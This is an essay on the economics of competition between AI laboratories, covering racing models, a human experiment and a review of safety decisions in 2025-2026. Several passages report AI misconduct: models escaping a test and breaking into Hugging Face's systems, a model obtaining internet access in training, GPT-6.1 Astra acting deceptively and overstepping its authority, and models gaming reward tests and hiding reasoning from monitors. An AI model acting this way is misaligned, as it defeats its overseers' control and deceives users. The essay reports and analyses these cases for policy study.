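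Private knowledge also produces an exception to the rule that more teams are more dangerous. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

### Sharing capability and sharing safety

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower their enmity by sharing technologies and discoveries. But under their formula, sharing can also make the race more dangerous, because it narrows the gap between teams. If team A gives team B a method that halves the gap from 0.2 to 0.1, the teams' enmity must also halve to keep A's safety at the same level.

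By contrast, if a shared safety method halves how much precautions slow every team down, it has the same effect as doubling the maximum capability, which cut the risk for two teams from 67 to 42 per cent. In this model, safety methods are therefore better to share than other methods. A leader has both a safety reason and a commercial one to keep those other methods from a close follower, but giving them to a developer far behind would do no harm unless that developer caught up.

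Real methods are harder to sort into those that change the gap and those that change the burden of precautions. Training AI from human judgments served both safety and commercial purposes, so it would have changed both.

### Racing for a prize that is worth less than nothing

In Armstrong's model, teams choose to give up safety, and money plays no part. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and putting more into safety lowers the risk of what they call doom. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI arrives with a higher risk of doom.

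They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race, even though the winner can expect to be worse off for achieving AGI.

A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose building AGI has a 60 per cent chance of earning the builder 100 and a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster that loses every firm 200. Building it is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, to the builder. If a rival builds it instead, the firm has no chance of the prize but still faces the risk of disaster, which is worth −80. Racing against one equal rival gives the firm an even chance of −20 or −80, or −50 on average, while staying out gives it −80. Both firms would prefer the 0 they would get if nobody built AGI, but neither can stop the other from building it by dropping out. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris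 (2026), the firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result about when firms deploy a system. A catastrophe hurts a firm equally whoever causes it, so a worse catastrophe gives the firm no more reason to let a rival go first and doesn't slow the race. In the paper's example, increasing the catastrophe's harm from 200 to 2,000 makes both options much worse, but going first is still better by 30.

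This depends on the firm believing that its own decision doesn't affect the risk. Suppose its entry makes both firms hurry. If the firm would lose 200 in the disaster, it should still enter as long as this raises the risk from 40 per cent to no more than 52. With a loss of 2,000, it should stay out if its entry would raise the risk above about 41.5 per cent. An executive who says the technology is coming anyway is assuming that the firm's decision doesn't affect the risk, and the whole case for racing depends on that assumption. Even the cautious version counts only the firm's own losses, and not those of people outside the industry, who would also suffer in the disaster but had no chance of the prize.

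The model gives some reason to doubt that assumption. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, because they have less to fear from finishing a little late. Kaplan's argument against Anthropic stopping alone would then be too strong, although a firm that stopped completely would improve its rivals' chances more than one that slowed down. The model also gives a reason to take executives seriously when they ask for regulation while racing, since a rule that binds every firm would ease the competitive pressure on each of them.

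Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. According to UChicago Harris, it can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they have room to spend on both speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above the critical number of firms, extra resources make the race more dangerous.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can make firms hurry, but can also make them hold back too much, each hoping to learn from a rival's experience with a risky system. Firms are more likely to hurry when their technologies are similar. The frontier laboratories all use much the same designs, so they are probably closer to that case.

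### When firms can respond to each other

In all of these models except the last two, each firm makes a single decision. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose any speed between a complete pause and full speed, and change it whenever they like. The paper considers Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal to slow AI development until safety research catches up.

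Safety improves at a steady rate, more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability exceeds what current safety methods can handle. Once the leader's capability exceeds that threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. The question is whether the firms will race or *pace*, meaning advance only as fast as safety does.

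Suppose a firm at full speed raises its own profit by 30 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 20 per cent, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year. If both pace, moving only as fast as safety, their profits grow by 5 per cent, so racing together gains each firm 5 percentage points a year. But a leader that paces while its rival races gives up half of its 30 per cent, or 15 points. In the simplest version, where the danger is the same at any distance beyond the threshold, these two numbers determine the outcome.

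| Chance of disaster per year beyond the threshold | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| 5% to 15% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 15% | Only pacing |

In the middle range, each firm prefers to match the other, whether the other paces or races. Both earn more if both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. This is a coordination problem, whereas Bob and Sally's radio station was a free-rider problem.

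If the annual chance of a disaster is below 5 per cent, an agreement to pace would collapse because both firms prefer to race. Racing may be the right choice for their profits, but it still endangers everyone else. At 4 per cent a year, the chance of a disaster within ten years is about a third. The firms in this model count only the profits they would lose, so the hazard externality is largest where they have the least reason to cooperate. Gan measures this externality separately from impatience and from the contest between laboratories.

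Faster safety research makes firms more willing to pace, because a firm that waits for safety gives up less growth. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of full speed, the two limits would fall from 5 and 15 per cent to 2 and 6 per cent. Firms that care more about future profits are also more willing to pace. But if safety is already far behind, the leader may race for ever, because it would have to stop advancing for a long time before it was safe again, and would be in danger the whole time. A laboratory that plans to slow down later may therefore wait so long that slowing down is no longer worthwhile.

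### Progress that rivals cannot see

Pacing works in the middle range because each firm knows the other will start racing if it does. This threat is weaker when a firm can hide what it is doing. In another version of the model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases an AI model after a fixed delay. A cheating firm can race for the whole delay before its rival notices, and by then it has a lead that the rival can't undo.

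In the same example, suppose the firms also discount future profits at 12 per cent a year. If the chance of disaster is 6 per cent a year, they can keep pacing as long as the delay is no more than about 17 months. If the chance is 10 per cent, they can tolerate a delay of nearly eight years, because cheating is more likely to end in a disaster in which the cheater loses everything. Above 15 per cent, they can keep pacing however long the delay is. Below 5 per cent, no amount of openness would be enough to keep them pacing.

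The example's seventeen months is longer than laboratories have recently kept their best models to themselves, but the example assumes profits that grow far more slowly than Anthropic's revenue has, and faster growth makes a secret lead worth more. The exact figure is less useful than the finding that concealment does most harm when the danger is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Two firms in that position would both benefit from letting an outsider such as METR see their internal models, provided each firm learned in time what the outsider had seen at the other.

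### Waiting for the other to stop

A related problem arises when firms have to stop developing altogether. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can never restart, and that the danger lasts only while any firm is still advancing the technology. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and then have no reason to continue.

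If the news takes time to arrive, a firm that stops first is stuck with its present technology while its rival gets further ahead and keeps risking a disaster that would ruin them both. If the delay is long enough, neither firm dares to stop. Racing until disaster strikes then becomes an equilibrium, even though both would be better off if they stopped together.

News of a stop may have to travel very slowly for racing for ever to become an equilibrium. In one of the paper's examples, if its units of time are taken as years, a race would last only one year on average before a disaster, yet racing for ever is an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. A stop that the rival copies is worth more than eight times as much as racing, so even a small chance that the news arrives in time makes stopping worth trying.

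With faster news, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, but each would rather stop second. This is a *war of attrition*, in which each side holds out, even though doing so harms it, because it hopes the other will give up first. The technology therefore advances past the point at which both firms would have stopped if they could see each other perfectly. The faster the news, the less a firm gains by stopping second, and the sooner one of them stops.

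Better monitoring can backfire when firms suspect that a rival would never stop. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm sees only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is reasonable. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, two reasonable firms can still both stop at the start, because waiting for that news would be too dangerous. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, the risk of waiting looks small enough that each firm waits, neither stops, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a reasonable rival will soon follow.

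All of this assumes that stopping development removes the danger. If the existing technology stays dangerous after development stops, Fudenberg and Koh find that a higher level of danger can make firms race for longer, because they have less of a future to protect and so lose less by taking a little more risk.

### Why openness helps in one model and hurts in another

The models appear to give contradictory advice about whether laboratories should reveal how capable they are.

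| Model | What the competitors can see | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Everyone's capability, before a single choice of safety | Higher than if they knew nothing |
| Fudenberg and Koh, two speeds | A rival's progress, with less delay | Lower in the middle range, otherwise no effect on whether they can pace |
| Fudenberg and Koh, stopping for good | That a rival has stopped, with less delay | Usually lower, but sometimes higher when trust is poor |

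The models differ mainly in whether a competitor can respond to what it learns. In Armstrong's model, teams choose only once, so a team can use information to judge how much safety it must give up to win, but the information can't deter anyone. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing, so a firm that speeds up has to expect its rival to do the same. Information lets the rival respond sooner, which makes cheating less attractive.

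This also explains why the models give different results for close races. In Armstrong's model, a tie is the worst position because the leader has no margin to give up for safety. In the pacing model, cooperation is easiest in a tie, and a leader may pause to let its rival catch up so that both can then pace. Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level, and either model could describe their race.

Which model fits better depends on how the decisive system arrives, if one ever does. If capability grows gradually over many releases, each laboratory has time to see what the others are doing and respond, and openness should help. If one last training run decides the outcome, there will be no later round in which to punish a rival for rushing. Telling two laboratories just before that run that they are equally advanced could make both less careful. Laboratories may not know which run is the last.

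What developers reveal also matters. News that a rival has slowed down or added a safeguard can reassure a competitor, whereas news that the rival is one month ahead may worry it. A laboratory can share either kind of news without publishing its training methods, which would change developers' capabilities.

Earlier work has studied some of the cases that fall between these models. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2024) examines how uncertainty about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. It is about states, which have different reasons from companies for minding a rival's victory.

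### An experiment with people

All these models assume that competitors work out their best strategy. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people actually do. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

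Participants played in pairs, each as a company seeking "technological supremacy". In every round they chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more that round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

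The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

In the 90 per cent group, two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds would have earned 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would have earned 6.8 each on average. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against an opponent who always chose Safe would have won the whole prize with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, for an average of about 99 points. Armstrong's team B faces the same temptation to be a little less safe than the leader.

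From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 90 or 60 per cent, and 64 per cent of the time when it was 10 per cent. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that people would be safer with a maximum risk of 90 per cent than with 60, but they found no difference (an effect of 0.03 standard deviations). The 10 per cent group differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, but the researchers added it after seeing how people in the first two groups behaved. A separate test of how willing people were to gamble did not predict their choices in the race.

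The results that gave the paper its title came from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns that nobody had predicted. The clearest was that participants tended to copy their opponents. If an opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would choose it too were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. The effect was weaker in the statistical model that the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others. In that model, the odds for participants who had just chosen Safe themselves were only 1.3 times as high, and chance could explain the difference (*p* = 0.057).

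The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title implies. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 per cent, which was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). When the analysis left out what people had done in the first round, the reduction was 21 per cent and no longer significant. Among people who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, however, those further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. Choosing Unsafe also put people ahead, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

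The experiment shows that many people will take large risks in a race even when both players would do much better by being careful, and it suggests that they copy a rival's risky choices. That fits the middle range of the pacing model, in which each side does what it expects the other to do. But the experiment doesn't show that competition caused the risks, because every participant had a rival and the same prize, and there was no group without competition to compare them with.

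Companies also differ from people playing for £2. They have boards, lawyers, regulators and reputations, and they face several rivals at once. They make fewer decisions and take months over them. Some of these differences should make companies more careful, but a company's prize is far larger, and its executives may have staked their careers on winning it.

The game differs most from the models in having no hazard externality, because an Unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it. A closer test of the models would let one player's Unsafe choices endanger the earnings of the other player, or of a third person outside the race, and would compare players who have a rival with players who don't.

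## How laboratories have handled safety under competition

After an AI safety summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published rules for handling the gravest dangers of their models, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic and OpenAI had published early versions of their rules in 2023. Readers can compare the promises in these rules with what the companies did in 2025 and 2026, when the leaders were nearly level.

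### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a set of if-then rules that did not depend on what competitors did. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't apply them in time, it would pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts.

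Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, a February 2026 rewrite of the policy, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The two lists differ most for AI that could greatly speed up research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that neither a powerful government's hackers nor the developer's own staff could use it to cause a catastrophe. For itself, it plans to try ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of its critical development work, and publish risk reports that an outside expert reviews. Anthropic could complete all of these steps without meeting its own recommendation.

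The policy attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the new version too: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had done little, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest standards alone. The research institute RAND had judged that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

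A company without rivals would have had the same trouble with tests and hackers, but it could have waited for solutions, as the old policy required, without losing customers or influence. Competition probably explains why Anthropic changed the rule before the rule could force it to stop.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the danger is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. These promises don't cover a close race against a competitor whose precautions are weak or unknown. Anthropic could still choose to delay then, but it hasn't said it will. Its offer to match other companies' restraint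 resembles the strategy that keeps both firms pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and it also works only if Anthropic can see what its competitors are doing.

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had tied its own rules to competitors' behaviour in a revision of its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A "High" ability makes an existing danger much worse, and a "Critical" one creates a new kind of danger. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share evidence that they are. Fortune (2025) reported immediate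 criticism of the clause, but there is no public sign that OpenAI has used it.

Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8. If a rival released an equally dangerous model with a score of 5, OpenAI could drop to just above 5. If the rival had the same clause, it could not then go lower, because it would have to stay above OpenAI. But if a company with no such clause released an equally dangerous model with a score of 1, both could drop almost to 1, so the least careful developer would set the limit.

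The reasoning behind the clause works best for misuse. If criminals can already get help from a competitor's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to help them. The reasoning works badly for models that act against their developers' wishes, because each such model adds to the danger. If OpenAI's model and a competitor's each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the combined chance is about 2 per cent, and OpenAI could halve it by making its own model safe. The condition about overall risk should stop OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards in that case, but OpenAI decides whether it has met the condition.

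### Less time for testing

OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers now had only days, and that people familiar with the work blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI's revised safety framework relies more on automated tests, and the company said automation had made its testing more efficient.

Both explanations may be true. By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing a new model about every four to six weeks, according to Daily Sabah. If every model still went through six months of tests, each company would have four to seven models in testing at any time. A small update to a well-tested model may need less time, but a company without rivals could have released fewer models and tested each one for longer.

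Anthropic has also changed its testing and security rules. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months' worth of post-training improvements to six, saying that the shorter interval had made teams test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025, the same month it first applied the safeguards of one security standard, it dropped that standard's requirement to protect models against sophisticated insiders. It said that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger lay elsewhere. Both changes would have suited a company in a hurry, but a careful company might also have made them, and Anthropic did not mention competitors in explaining either.

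Some safety reports have come late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a report on it about three weeks later, saying that the first release had been experimental. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report in August. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, although the model beat some of OpenAI's existing models at programming. The company told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). The framework OpenAI published the day after the launch requires it to test every frontier model, but smaller updates only if they might cross a danger threshold. The decision may therefore have followed the rules, but OpenAI decides which models count as frontier models.

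Competition is a plausible reason for the late reports, because a company that delays a release until its report is ready gives its rivals extra weeks to get ahead. But Google and OpenAI did not mention competition in their explanations, and a company can also publish late because it gives reports a low priority.

Changes to safety teams are even harder to interpret. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team in February 2026. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). A reorganisation is weak evidence that a company is taking less care over safety, because staff can continue the same work in another part of the company.

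A model's design can also make it harder to supervise. According to ZURB, a design company that also covers AI, GPT-6 Astra does some of its reasoning inside the network instead of writing it out in readable steps. OpenAI acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warned of "a race to the bottom on architectures". That would happen if other developers adopted similar designs to keep up, which is so far a prediction. According to its safety overview, OpenAI also added an alignment test that can block a model before employees start to use it.

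### OpenAI's pauses and the cancelled release

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet, and later restarted them one by one under stricter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

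On 7 August OpenAI also announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Its framework required extra safeguards during development at that level, and Fortune (2026) calls the two-week pause the first time OpenAI had interrupted development over safety. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) notes that members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill at the time. OpenAI had written the safeguard requirement more than a year earlier, so the bill can't have prompted it, though it may have made the requirement harder to ignore.

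These precautions took computing power and time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. With the same number of chips, a laboratory that monitors everything can therefore do about 17 per cent less of that work than a rival that monitors nothing. A two-week pause is longer than the eight days for which Anthropic led alone in November.

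OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, only 27 days after announcing the slowdown. It planned to give paying subscribers access within days, with the model's strongest hacking abilities still restricted. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes a company trying to regain the initiative from Anthropic. That rivalry may well have shortened the pause, though it did not prevent it.

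On 20 September another OpenAI model, still in training, got limited internet access through a badly configured network service. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During that halt it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said Astra was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that Astra had also been more deceptive in tests.

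OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that week. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Releasing a model that OpenAI knew to be deceptive would have helped the attorney general's case. The article also reports that Anthropic launched its Sonnet 5.5 model on the day of the cancellation.

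The flaws also made GPT-6.1 a worse product. A customer who hands work to an AI agent needs to know what it did, and can switch to Claude if the agent lies. Competition can therefore encourage laboratories to prevent faults that customers notice, but it does much less to prevent faults that customers don't notice or that harm somebody else.

OpenAI had been ready to offer GPT-6.1 in ChatGPT and its coding tool, so a shortage of computing power is a poor explanation for the cancellation. The company planned to train the same base model further for later versions, and it released GPT-6.2 on 17 November. The cancellation delayed OpenAI's next flagship by roughly two to seven weeks, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out.

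### Why Mythos and Argon went to a few users first

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, citing concern about the model's hacking ability. It gave access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, which it later extended to about 150 more. Anthropic had also said that the model was very expensive to run and that it wanted to make it more efficient before any general release. When chips are scarce, a company has a commercial reason to offer such a model to a few important customers. No public evidence shows how much safety and cost each influenced the decision to limit the release.

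In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls, Xataka reports. The law required the suspension, so this was not voluntary restraint. In September, however, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not.

Google first gave access to Gemini 4 Argon to the cybersecurity workers in its Fairwind programme. After more safety tests, it planned to extend access to paying customers and to subscribers on a plan that starts at €100 a month. A shortage of chips could explain why Google began with few users and then chose expensive subscriptions, but not why it picked cybersecurity workers first.

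A laboratory may leave a model unreleased for reasons other than caution. In August Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It said its staff used one of these, "Model 2", heavily for coding and generating data.

Fear of lawsuits may encourage companies to promise less. A lawyer told TechCrunch that customers or regulators can accuse a company of deceptive marketing if it makes a very specific safety promise and breaks it. ZURB cites this as one reason laboratories say little about how they would contain an escaped model. When the group Guidelight AI Standards graded five laboratories' published containment plans, OpenAI came first with only 3 out of 5, and Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. Fear of lawsuits could also have given Anthropic a reason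 to replace firm commitments with public goals, although Anthropic did not cite it.

### What insiders say

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving the company. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But he also believed that Anthropic was trying its best, and he stayed at the company.

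Two days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had restarted its largest training run nine days before he published this.

Some insiders blame competition. Another researcher who spoke out that week said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Fortune (2026). Jeremy Hadfield, a product manager at Anthropic, supported a petition to slow AI development, writing that the pace "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety".

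On 24 November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen anonymous sources who described a widening gap between the power of the companies' models and people's ability to control them. Many employees doubted that their company could ever safely release its strongest internal models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, they worried mainly that reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat on the tests that earn it rewards, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the companies could fix these problems, while others wanted training to stop. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

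OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Anthropic had also delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Neither company disputed in its answer that the strongest models are hard to control.

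Two dozen sources are a small fraction of the staff at two large companies, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Some critics also dismiss the companies' official warnings as marketing. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI hype, said in June that the companies' talk of a slowdown sounded like an attempt to calm the public before they sold shares. Marketing is a poor explanation for the employees' warnings, because many of them own shares that could lose value if the public believed them. Their testimony is good evidence that people who work with these models worry about the danger, but weaker evidence of what executives would do without rivals, since most employees don't take part in those decisions.

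### What the companies might have done without rivals

Nobody can observe how OpenAI or Anthropic would have acted without the other. The judgments in this table are therefore based on the timing of each decision, the reasons the company gave, and whether those reasons would also apply to a company with no competitors.

| Case | Competition as a cause | Probable choice without rivals |
|---|---|---|
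| Anthropic's new policy, February 2026 | Stated, along with other reasons | Keep the promise to pause, but revise the tests and security rules |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | Stated | No such clause |
| Shorter tests at OpenAI | Plausible; insiders blamed it | Some shortening through automation, but less |
| Late or missing safety reports | Plausible | Earlier reports from Google and xAI; perhaps still none for GPT-4.1 |
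| Anthropic's changes to test intervals and security | A guess | Possibly the same |
| OpenAI's pause and the quick release of Astra | Plausible for the speed of the release | A pause at least as long and a later release |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | A guess | Probably still a cancellation or a delay |
| Limited access to Mythos | A guess | Limited access, perhaps for longer |
| Staged release of Argon | A guess | Much the same |

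Contrary to the assumption behind the table, a company without rivals might be less concerned about safety than it is now. Its customers couldn't switch to another company if its models deceived them, and no competitor would be looking for its mistakes. But it would also have less reason to build dangerous models so soon, which could matter more than how carefully it tested them.

Anthropic's promise to delay if it gets clearly ahead could provide a better test of whether competition has been holding back its caution. If it gained such a lead and couldn't show that the danger was contained, slowing down would suggest that competition had been the obstacle. Continuing at full speed would make competition look more like an excuse.

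## Arrangements that would make contributing pay

A laboratory that hurries improves its own chance of winning and leaves most of the added danger to others. To make sharing or restraint worthwhile, an arrangement has to remove at least one of these advantages. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a model in November 2026 that measures the two separately, so it can be used to compare proposals that otherwise have little in common.

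### Two forces behind the race

In the model, several equal laboratories pass through a dangerous period that starts when AI can do the work of a machine-learning engineer and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. During this period, an AI at any laboratory could escape its developers' control, which would destroy the value of all the laboratories. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A larger share gets the laboratory through the period sooner but leaves less time for safety research.

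Gan adds up this danger over the whole period into a hazard, *H*, so that the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). The *value of a month*, *V*, is how much *H* would fall if every laboratory took one month longer. In the main version of the model, *V* is higher when laboratories move faster.

Suppose one of *N* laboratories finishes a month later. Its own models carry only 1/*N* of the industry's danger, so the delay lowers *H* by only *V*/*N*. The laboratory also gets its money later, which reduces the value of that money by the monthly discount rate, *r*, and it falls behind its rivals. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) is the decisiveness of the contest. If the contest decides a share π (pi) of the laboratories' combined final value, a laboratory that starts with an equal chance of 1/*N* loses κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* of its expected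 value by falling a month behind.

Each laboratory speeds up until the two sides balance, at *V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Multiplying by *N* gives the condition for a race:

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Gan's main case has three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.25 for discounting, plus 0.50 for the hazard externality, plus 7.5 for the contest, or about 8.3 per cent a month. A racing laboratory refuses another month of delay unless *V* is at least that high. If a common rule slowed all three together, the delay would remove the whole of *V* and nobody's odds would change, so they would accept it whenever *V* was above 0.25. Gan's equations give these results:

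| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
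| Three racing, with π cut to 0.25 | 8.4% | 29 months | 49% |

All of these figures depend on assumptions, and Gan does not offer them as forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the κ that would make them do so. The 7.5 is therefore the amount the contest must contribute to explain the assumed speed, not a measured value.

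Two other assumptions help explain why the common rule almost stops capability research. The first is that computing power doubles every six months, so after 69 months a laboratory has nearly 3,000 times what it started with. The second is that each year of safety research removes almost two thirds of the danger at every later stage. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

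The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which of the two forces is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33 per cent, which leaves 39 per cent of the difference for the contest. The two forces amplify each other, because a laboratory that ignores most of the danger is freer to pursue the prize.

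If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, removing the contest alone closes 69 per cent of the gap, and removing the externality alone closes 80 per cent. So people who disagree about how dangerous the period is may also disagree about which force to deal with first. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, the model cannot reproduce the assumed speed, because impatience and the externality would push laboratories past it even without the contest.

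### Why complete pooling slows everyone down

With complete pooling, the laboratories in Gan's model share one frontier and reach the end at the same time. More research no longer gives any of them a head start, so the contest disappears.

A shared frontier also removes the hazard externality. When frontiers are separate, a laboratory that finishes a month sooner keeps the whole benefit of that month but adds only a third of *V* to the hazard. Bringing the end forward by a month on a shared frontier adds all of *V*. The laboratory then weighs the same danger against the same benefit as the industry would under a common rule, so it chooses the same pace without anyone setting a limit.

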